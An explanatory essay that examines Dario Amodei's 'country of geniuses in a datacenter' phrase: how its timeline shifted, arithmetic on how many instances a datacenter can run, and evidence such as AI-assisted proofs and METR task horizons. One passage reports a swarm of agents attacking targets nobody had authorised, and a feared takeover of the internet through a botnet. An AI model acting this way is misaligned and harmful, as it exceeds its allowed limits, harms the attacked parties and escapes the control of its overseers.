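# The "country of geniuses in a datacenter": what the idea claims and whether it holds

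## What the phrase means and where it comes from

"Country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a phrase that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, uses for an AI system he thinks may be close. The system would be millions of copies of one program running at once, each more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and much faster than a person. Amodei and Anthropic have used the phrase since October 2024 in essays, speeches and submissions to governments. Over that time, both the expected date and what the phrase refers to have changed.

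The phrase comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay by Amodei about the good that AI might do. He wanted to predict what would happen to medicine, neuroscience, poverty, government and work in the five to ten years after AI reached a certain level, so he had to define that level. He called it "powerful AI", gave it six properties, and summarized them as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

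### The definition

Today's leading AI systems are large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and it takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers train the model by running vast amounts of text and other material through it and adjusting the numbers little by little so that its output improves. Training takes many specialised chips working together for weeks or months. A datacenter is the building, or group of buildings, that houses these chips and their power supply and cooling. Running the trained model to get output is called inference. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word, and it produces them one at a time.

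A finished model is a file of numbers, and its owner can run many copies of it at once. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own task and its own working context, which is the text it is processing. Instances of one model share all their numbers, so they differ mostly because of their contexts. An agent is an instance that someone has given a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or code editor, and that acts over many steps without a new prompt at each one.

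Amodei's list, in plain words, runs as follows:

1. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove theorems that nobody has proved, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
2. It has every channel that a person working remotely has: text, sound, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, and it does all this more skilfully than the most capable humans.
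3. Someone can hand it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it goes off and does the task as a smart employee would, asking when something is unclear.
4. It has no body, but it can operate any tool, robot or laboratory instrument that a computer can control. In theory it could design new ones for its own use.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of instances of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may hold it back.
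6. The instances can work on unrelated tasks, or they can collaborate the way people do, perhaps with some groups of them fine-tuned (that is, given extra training) for particular jobs.

The last two items, the number of instances and their ability to divide up work, turn the description of a single extraordinary remote employee into that of a country. Amodei said only that the number matched the size of the computer clusters projected for about 2027. The reasoning behind it is that training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one instance of it, so a company that has just finished training a model has the machines to run a great many instances.

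Amodei explained his speed estimate, 10 to 100 times human speed, in a footnote. The AI systems of 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A person reading 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word page, so the model reads about 60 times faster. If the person takes half an hour to write that page, the model, at some 33 tokens a second, writes about 90 times faster. The range is therefore a fair description of reading and writing. It is a weaker guide to how fast a model finishes a project, where much of the time may go on waiting or false starts. The range could also change, because larger models run more slowly and better chips run them faster. Amodei noted that these two effects had roughly cancelled out so far, but they may not continue to do so.

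He uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He mentions that researchers dispute whether this is one ability or several, but sets the question aside. It matters for the phrase because, if the abilities are separate, a model can be a genius at one and ordinary at another.

AI that generally matches human abilities is more often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Amodei finds that term imprecise and thinks it has gathered science-fiction baggage and hype, so he prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". This fits his worry, at the start of the essay, that the small community discussing radical AI futures does so in a tone that makes other people take the claims less seriously. "Country of geniuses" may not carry less baggage, but the six properties behind it are more specific than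 many definitions of AGI. Someone could in principle test a model against most of them.

### Uses of the phrase, 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 essay, Amodei thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he set the question of timing aside to write about what would follow. He used the phrase to argue for a middle position, rejecting both the view that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days or even seconds and the view that it would add very little because data and social factors set the pace of progress. He expected five factors, including the speed of experiments, to limit what the geniuses could do at first, but he still thought they might defeat most diseases within five to ten years.

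Four months later the phrase had moved into international politics. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic issued a statement that called the summit a missed opportunity and likened the coming AI systems to a new state of highly intelligent people appearing on the global stage. This would happen "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly no later than 2030, an outer limit the essay had not given. The essay had used "country" mostly to convey the number of geniuses, but Anthropic now drew the kind of conclusions one might draw about a foreign power. It argued that democracies should keep ahead of authoritarian states and govern the supply of chips, and that governments should enforce openness about companies' safety plans and measure the dangers themselves. It also warned of what might be the largest change to the global labour market in history, and asked governments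 to monitor it.

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) used the phrase in its response to a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for ideas on a national AI plan. The submission calls the country of geniuses "a useful conceptual framework", but its definition of powerful AI has only four properties. It leaves out the millions of instances, their speed and their ability to work together, so the phrase is an odd fit for what is now a description of a single remote employee. The definition also lowers the standard of ability slightly, from smarter than a Nobel laureate to "matching or exceeding" one.

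The submission said that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's web page announcing the submission was firmer, saying that the company expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. It credited this forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written only that 2026 was the earliest he thought possible. Anthropic used the forecast to ask for federal testing of AI models for security risks, tighter export controls on chips, better security at AI companies, faster adoption of AI across government, and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027.

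Amodei repeated all six properties almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, when he turned from the benefits of AI to its dangers. He assumed a decent chance that powerful AI would arrive within one to two years and a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few, though he wrote that it could also be considerably further out. He based this on a decade of steady improvement as developers added computing power (a regularity that researchers call scaling laws) and on AI already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. In a footnote he cited an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. That was real progress since 2024, but still far short of the tasks lasting weeks in his definition.

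Here Amodei asked the reader to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to think about them as a national security adviser would. He introduced the number with "say", so it is best read as an illustration. The speeds are also inexact. He wrote in one sentence that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that the country could take ten actions for every one that humans take. He used the picture to argue for precautions by AI companies, transparency laws and controls on chip exports, and he wanted rules kept limited until there was stronger evidence of danger.

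Some coverage hedged Amodei's prediction less than he did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief" that we will face the country of geniuses within a year or two, while his essay speaks of a decent chance. Fortune (2026), which led with the threat to national security, kept the "may". In the summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the host writes that Amodei thinks the country of geniuses is "just a few years away". The topics listed there include whether Anthropic is buying too little computing power for a company that expects this.

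Amodei used the phrase in Delhi in February 2026, at the fourth of the global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. According to Kankar (2026), who covered the speech for AI Spectrum India, he compared AI progress to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He called for urgency about governance and suggested that models may surpass most humans at most tasks "within a limited time horizon". That is a far lower bar than surpassing Nobel laureates in most fields, but anyone who heard the two claims together could easily have taken them for one forecast.

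By June 2026 Amodei was using the country of geniuses to show how slow legislatures are. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI can go from an amusing toy to a full country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. It forecasts that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for just another year or two. Anthropic had until then asked mainly for measures such as transparency rules and export controls. Amodei now wanted binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft. This would include compulsory tests and audits, and the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail them.

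In September he went further and called for a slowdown. He had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, since in January he had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology untenable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He calls this the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, after one of the victims, a company that hosts AI models. He described the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The ability of many instances to work together was the sixth property on his 2024 list, which presented it as a benefit.

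In that essay, he feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, using a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Slowing down might give companies "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and he wanted them to use that time to make the models safe. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles. One is a set of speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

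### Has he said that it has arrived?

Amodei does not appear to have said that the country of geniuses already exists. He comes closest in the November essay, where he writes that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", but this describes a process still under way. In June he had said it was probably a year or two away. The September argument for gaining time before models reach critical levels makes sense only if they have not reached them yet.

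The near end of Amodei's range moved about eighteen months later between October 2024 and June 2026, but his best guess may not have changed. In October 2024 he gave the earliest date he thought possible, which was the start of 2026. In June 2026 he said what was likely if a trend held, and his "a year or two", read literally, starts in the middle of 2027. Someone whose best guess had always been 2027 or 2028 could have made both forecasts.

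The claim on Anthropic's web page of March 2025 is easier to check because it included an expected window of late 2026 or early 2027. The estimate Amodei gave in June 2026 begins a few months after that window closes, which suggests the company's forecast was probably somewhat early. If AI companies do slow down, as he proposed in September 2026, the date will depend partly on their choice, and a late arrival will not show that he misjudged the technology.

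### The claims inside the phrase

The phrase contains several claims, and any of them can be true while others are false. Two people who both say they expect a country of geniuses may therefore expect different things, since Anthropic itself could drop a third of the definition and keep the name.

The claim about numbers is that a datacenter can run millions of instances at once. This depends on chips, electricity and the size of the model, not on whether the instances are geniuses. A company could run millions of instances of a mediocre model. The claim about ability is separate, and it combines several claims. A model might outdo laureates at mathematics and still plan an experiment worse than a competent technician, or answer hard questions well and lose track of a task that lasts a week. The claim about speed is also separate. A model that reaches a laureate's level only by writing out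 enormous amounts of reasoning for each answer may produce tokens at 50 times human speed and still finish no sooner than the laureate.

Even if all three hold, it is unclear how much the millionth instance would add to the work of the first thousand, since in many projects one step has to wait for another. The idea that instances would cooperate as well as human colleagues do is a separate claim. Colleagues bring different training and experience to a problem, whereas instances of one model start out the same. Even a large, able and well-organised population could still spend most of its time waiting for cells to grow, for data or for permission.

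"Geniuses" sets the level of ability at that of the best human experts or somewhat above, and suggests a population that stays there. Amodei himself thinks this unlikely. He wrote in a footnote to the 2024 essay that powerful AI would probably help to make still more powerful AI, though with a smaller effect than people might imagine. "Country" suggests inhabitants with common interests and perhaps a policy of their own, but the six properties include neither, and they describe software that a company owns and runs.

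## How many instances a datacenter can run

The claim about the number of instances rests on reusing the machines that trained the model. It is the easiest claim to check because it needs only arithmetic and some facts about chips. Amodei's figures vary, though. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes of "millions of instances" in one line and "these million copies" in the next, and elsewhere he imagines 50 million people. A simple calculation supports one million much better than 50 million.

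### From a training run to a population

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, as the research institute Epoch AI explains in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token.

Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it. For a model with N parameters, the computer first runs the text forward through the model, which takes 2N operations per token, and then works backward to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

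Suppose the training lasted T seconds. The cluster was then doing 6ND/T operations a second. If it is equally efficient at inference, the number of tokens it can process per second is

(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T

The size of the model cancels out of the calculation. If a company builds a cluster ten times as large and uses it to train a model ten times as large, on the same data and in the same time, it can run no more instances than before. The number rises only if the cluster processes more training data per second.

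A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) can process about 5.2 million tokens a second when running that model, because running it takes about a third as much compute per token as training it. That is enough for about 520,000 instances at 10 tokens a second, or 158,000 at 33, roughly the writing speed in Amodei's 2024 footnote. Fifty million instances at 33 tokens a second would need about 317 such clusters.

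Larger training runs give more instances. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected that a run of 2 × 10^28 operations would end in March 2027 and produce a model with about 10 trillion parameters. If the run takes the twelve months Dean allows, the same arithmetic gives about 32 million tokens a second, or some 960,000 instances at 33 tokens a second each. That is close to Amodei's "million copies" in 2027, the year he named, though it rests on a forecast from April 2025.

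### Number against speed

A datacenter has a fixed amount of computing power, so if the company wants each instance to run ten times faster, it can run at most a tenth as many.

How fast an instance is, compared with a person, depends on what the person is doing. The writer in Amodei's footnote produces about 0.4 tokens a second. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, used the speed of human thought instead. They put it at around 380 words a minute, or a little over 8 tokens a second. On the cluster with 5.2 million tokens a second, the choices look like this:

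| Tokens a second per instance | Speed against a person writing | Speed against a person thinking | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 10× | 0.4× | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 27× | 1.2× | 520,000 |
| 33 | 90× | 4× | 158,000 |
| 83 | 220× | 10× | 63,000 |
| 833 | 2,200× | 100× | 6,300 |

So this cluster can run a million instances at ten times the speed at which a human writes out a finished page. It falls short by a factor of 16 if the million instances must run at ten times the speed of human thought, and by a factor of 160 at a hundred times that speed. Thinking seems the fairer comparison, because current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and most of their tokens never appear in the finished page.

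Human workdays are a better unit than instances because they do not depend on how the company divides the cluster's output among instances. The cluster produces about 450 billion tokens a day. Denain and colleagues estimate that a person thinking for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so the cluster does 1.9 million human workdays of work each day, whether it runs 520,000 slow instances or 6,300 very fast ones. The number of workdays exceeds the number of slow instances mostly because each instance works around the clock, the equivalent of three eight-hour shifts.

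In practice, speeding up each instance reduces the number of instances more than proportionally. Chips generate text for many instances in a batch so that they can fetch the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch. Smaller batches run faster but waste more of the hardware. Dean considered 1,000 of the inference chips he expected in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. The chips could run 440,000 instances at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 instances at 1,350. The second arrangement makes each instance 30 times faster but runs 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by a factor of about 15.

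### Memory, context and wasted work

The formula 3D/T assumes that inference uses the chips as efficiently as training does and that every token is useful work, but neither assumption is quite true.

Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. N then stands for the active parameters in both training and inference, so it still cancels. But the chips have to keep all the parameters in memory.

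The speed at which chips read memory usually limits generation, because they must read the model's parameters again for each new token. Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and reading them once takes almost a millisecond. With only a few users, the arithmetic units are mostly idle during the read. Adding users increases total output until there are about 870 on the rack, if each has a context of about 8,000 tokens. Beyond that, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding users only slows generation for everyone.

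Real hardware also falls short of its specifications. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. That cut the estimate for the rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

Long contexts matter much more. To avoid processing the whole context again for every new token, the chips store intermediate results for each token already in it, and they have to read this store back each time the model writes another token. The store takes up about 280 megabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens and grows in proportion. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, some 3.4 million of them at the end of 2025, could produce in total if they all ran Kimi K2.6:

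| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written a second, all chips together |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the top row to the bottom, with the same model and chips. The geniuses' output would be near the bottom of that range, because an agent that has spent days on a problem has to keep a lot of information in context.

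Reading new material also uses computing capacity, since a token takes about 2N operations whether the model reads it or writes it. If each instance on the example cluster reads 25 new tokens for every one it writes, the cluster can support only about 6,000 instances writing at 33 tokens a second, instead of 158,000. The actual reduction may well be smaller, because agents often return to the same files and can reuse stored results instead of processing the files again.

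Reasoning also uses tokens. On METR's software tasks, according to Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At 33 tokens a second, that would take between 50 minutes and more than eight hours, so an instance that writes 90 times faster than a person can still finish the task later. At this rate, a human workday's worth of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the cluster's output from 1.9 million workdays to between 56,000 and 560,000.

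Failed attempts reduce the figure further. If an instance succeeds half the time, and someone can tell which attempts succeeded, each finished task takes two attempts on average. At a success rate of 10% it takes ten. If nobody can tell which attempts succeeded, running more of them does not help, and someone has to spend time checking.

### Published estimates

Amodei's reasoning appeared earlier in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power needed for human-level AI partly by comparing it with the brain. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations and that running it would take 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300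 million years. With the computing power used to train the system, the developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, which he put at 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

His assumptions about training make his answer so much larger. If his system produced 10 tokens a second, it would have 5 trillion parameters and have trained on about 33 quadrillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the 15 trillion in the example above. Nobody has trained a language model on nearly that much data. Two years later, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, still wrote of hundreds of millions of AGIs that could automate AI research.

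Dean's estimate comes closest to Amodei's picture. He expected the leading AI company in early 2027 to run about 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, which he treats as around 20 times human thinking speed. The copies would use only 6% of the company's computing power, because AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. If the company gave all its chips to the copies, and the other chips ran them equally well, it could run about 5 million. That would meet both of Amodei's conditions, millions of instances and at least ten times human speed, even on the stricter comparison with thinking. But Dean calls his breakdown of the company's computing use a best guess, and the numbers depend on chips that did not exist when he wrote.

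By Dean's figures, the 300,000 copies would use computing power equal to 400,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the 550 watts per H100-equivalent that he projected for 2027, they would draw 220 megawatts, or about 730 watts per copy. Fifty million copies running at the same speed would draw about 37 gigawatts, more than half of the 62 gigawatts he expected all the world's AI datacenters to draw in 2027.

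Denain and colleagues estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI's models were generating each day in 2025. They first worked from the number of chips, assuming that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference and that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, and got 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. They then worked from usage, assuming about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day plus an allowance for other software that calls the model, and got around 20 trillion. They settled on 19 trillion.

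If a workday is 240,000 tokens, the estimate is 80 million digital workers. If a workday is instead based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks, the estimate is 2.4 to 24 million. Their combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. They also mention an older method, dividing the available computing power by that of a human brain, which gives only about 100,000.

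This is well above the figure for the example cluster, mainly because OpenAI has many more chips than the example needs. A model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. Denain and colleagues thought that OpenAI's inference chips could do slightly more than that in a day. A company in this position does not have to wait for its training cluster to come free. However, the 7 million were digital workers only for the tasks that GPT-5 could do, and Denain and colleagues said explicitly that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

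In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimates more roughly, from prices, that an H100 does about an hour of expert work in half an hour, again on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024 would supply 8 million hours of work every hour. Milkweed compares this with about a billion human knowledge workers and concludes that AI is still small.

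The 2026 estimates are higher, partly because there are more chips. Epoch AI's May estimate for the Nvidia chips assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second, almost exactly the speed in Amodei's footnote. Dividing the estimated total tokens per second by 35 gives at most 570 million simultaneous instances of Kimi K2.6 with short contexts and 14 million with long ones. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. An October 2026 report by Jason Li, summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, uses the supply of high-speed memory, measured serving speeds and the cost of an hour of an agent's work. It estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

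Fifty million is inside that range, so it is a reasonable estimate for the whole world in about 2027. It is much too high for one datacenter, and probably for one company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that users other than the leading developers have much of the world's AI computing power, although OpenAI and Anthropic could use a larger share in the next few years.

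Actual use is harder to compare. Anthropic's main internal platform had roughly 30,000 agents in September 2026, which is about a fifth of what the example cluster could run and less than a thousandth of 50 million. But this is only one platform for Anthropic's own work, and the company also needs its chips for customers and training. Google claimed to be processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. Epoch AI took this to mean around 130 million output tokens a second, which is what about 4 million instances would write at 33 tokens a second. Many of those tokens are presumably in summaries of search results, so millions of instances are clearly possible when the work is easy and the contexts are short.

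### The cost of the first expert-level systems

All these estimates base the cost of running an instance on today's models or on a guess about a future one. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that the first human-level systems could cost far more to run. Developers can improve a model by training it on more data with more computing power, or by letting it reason for longer each time someone uses it. They pay for training once, however many instances they run, but they pay for longer reasoning with every use.

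If developers rely on longer reasoning to reach expert level, fewer copies of the first expert-level systems will be able to run at once, which will reduce their impact. Suppose the first such system needs 100 times as many tokens for each piece of work. The example cluster then does the work of 1,580 instances instead of 158,000, which is closer to the size of a large research institute than a country. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also predicts fewer simultaneous copies of each new model. It adds that the best-performing system could use many orders of magnitude more computing power than weaker ones.

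Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of Ord's analysis but argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running benchmarks on current and older models, and found that the price of a given score had been falling roughly five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a hundredfold handicap disappears in two to three years. At the slowest rate consistent with Epoch AI's figure, it takes about four.

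But these prices can also fall because companies compete harder or accept smaller margins, and they cover only things that models can already do. Nobody has measured how fast the cost of a Nobel laureate's work falls once a model can do it.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more tokens partly because they now complete larger tasks. A week's work costs more than an hour's when a person does it too, so it is easy to overstate how much more expensive AI work has become. The size of the population depends on whether a model needs more tokens for the same amount of work, and Redwood Research thinks that most recent progress probably does not come from using more tokens in this way.

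Denain and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 an hour. If the first genius cost 100 times as much as GPT-5, an hour of its work would cost $100 to $1,000. Companies would surely pay that for a Nobel laureate's work on a promising drug, but not for most of the jobs that millions of instances would have to do.

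Ord's objection is therefore strong for the first year or two after such a system appears and weaker after that. How long the scarcity lasts also depends on who else wants the chips. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to generate tokens, for a model of fixed size, to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, while its rough measures of demand have been growing about tenfold a year. If that continues, the best models will become more expensive to use even as older levels of ability get cheaper. If the example cluster's capacity grew at the same rate as the world's, with no gain in efficiency, 158,000 instances would become 50 million in a little under five years.

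## What makes an instance a "genius"

Whether a datacenter full of instances amounts to a country of geniuses depends on what each instance can do. A Nobel laureate can usually answer questions that defeat other experts. She can also run a project for years, get better at her work by doing it, and occasionally think of a new question or method. In people these abilities often go together, so the word "genius" covers them all. An AI system can have some of them and lack others. In November 2026 a mathematician and an AI model proved a conjecture that had been unproved since 1859. That same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents failed at slightly more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

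### Solving problems that someone else has set

The easiest ability to test is answering hard questions with known answers, and few such tests in mathematics still challenge the best models. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of original problems, the hardest of which, Tier 4, are at research level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models. Corrections to the problem set could hardly account for a rise that large.

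Open problems are a stronger test, since nobody has an answer that could have been in the training data. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions or can break down. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI had written out its results in full in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing the Guardian, reported that the effort used 10,000 AI systems and cost $15 million, and described the result as solving part of the problem.

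It is unclear how much of this the agents worked out for themselves. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already been working on the problem with Claude and with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, following a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, also mathematicians, had begun. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close, and that Buckmaster said OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. In November, according to an agency report in Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, mathematicians thought the proof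 appeared correct but had not fully vetted it. If it is right, it is good evidence that agents can complete a very difficult proof, but much weaker evidence that they could have found the approach alone.

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. It warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so there may be fewer than 722 new theorems.

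The Riemann hypothesis gave the clearest result. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, meaning every input at which the function equals zero, is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In an example from Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem* (2026), a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error has a guaranteed limit, even for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes.

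Alpöge published a proof on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks' work with an internal version of Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note instead of a paper. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main mathematical library, certified the proof the next day.

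They had to establish that the theorem at the end of the code was the Riemann hypothesis and that every step toward it was valid. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the library's statement of the hypothesis, and proof checkers separate from Lean checked an exported copy of the proof. The separate checkers mattered because the security company Trail of Bits had shown in September, in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), that a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 let a tiny bogus proof pass. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran the Riemann proof on his own computer, and he told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had seen verifications by at least three other professional mathematicians. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more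 general version. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award him its prize.

Outsiders can check the proof, but they have to rely on Alpöge's account of who did what. He says that he steered the work toward the right setting and that Claude then supplied the decisive step. Mathematicians had long known how to prove an analogous statement about function fields, using a property called multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. In his account, Claude replaced multiplicity with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, which is some reason to treat his account with caution, although mathematicians would not normally want to give up credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis.

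Brian Conrad, another mathematician, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal for his work on primes, was "super excited" but said no human fully understands it yet. That may change, as Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic seems to have published how many instances the work took or what it cost.

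This result seems to meet any standard for solving assigned mathematics problems, at least when an expert is steering. But bad attempts matter unusually little in mathematics. A system that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 can still prove a theorem, because the checker can reject the failures with almost no effort. Most work has no such checker, so how often the system is right matters a great deal.

### Doing an expert's whole job

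Amodei's definition requires a model that can take on tasks lasting days or weeks. METR measures progress toward this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Length is the time a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours at 50%. Its horizon at 80% was about 4 hours, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

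Some simple arithmetic shows why the success rate makes so much difference. Suppose a model has the same chance of going wrong in each hour of a task, and cannot recover once it has. If its horizon at 50% success is h hours, the chance that it completes a task of t hours is

2^(−t/h)

and the longest task it completes with probability p is h × log₂(1/p). A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would then have these horizons at higher standards:

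| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |

Mythos comes fairly close to the second row. Opus 4.5 did worse than the formula predicts, which is an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. To complete a 40-hour task four times in five, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 124 hours, or three working weeks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, makes the same complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He points out that we learn little about reliability, which he sees as the main problem with these systems, from a 50% standard, and that METR's graph covers only software development. The estimates are also very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure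 AI performance*).

The tasks are easier than real work in several ways, as METR acknowledges. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list: a computer can score every task, none involves interacting with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that real tasks connect to other tasks, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues may disagree afterward about whether someone did it well. Employees spend much of the day dealing with these difficulties.

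Naam compared the benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own researchers' use of agents. At 80% success, the agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while someone who knows the particular code may be up to ten times faster. It seems plausible that the messiness of real work explains the remaining factor of three or four. The figures also depend on which jobs researchers choose to hand over. They are improving, though. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours in October, up from 13% in March.

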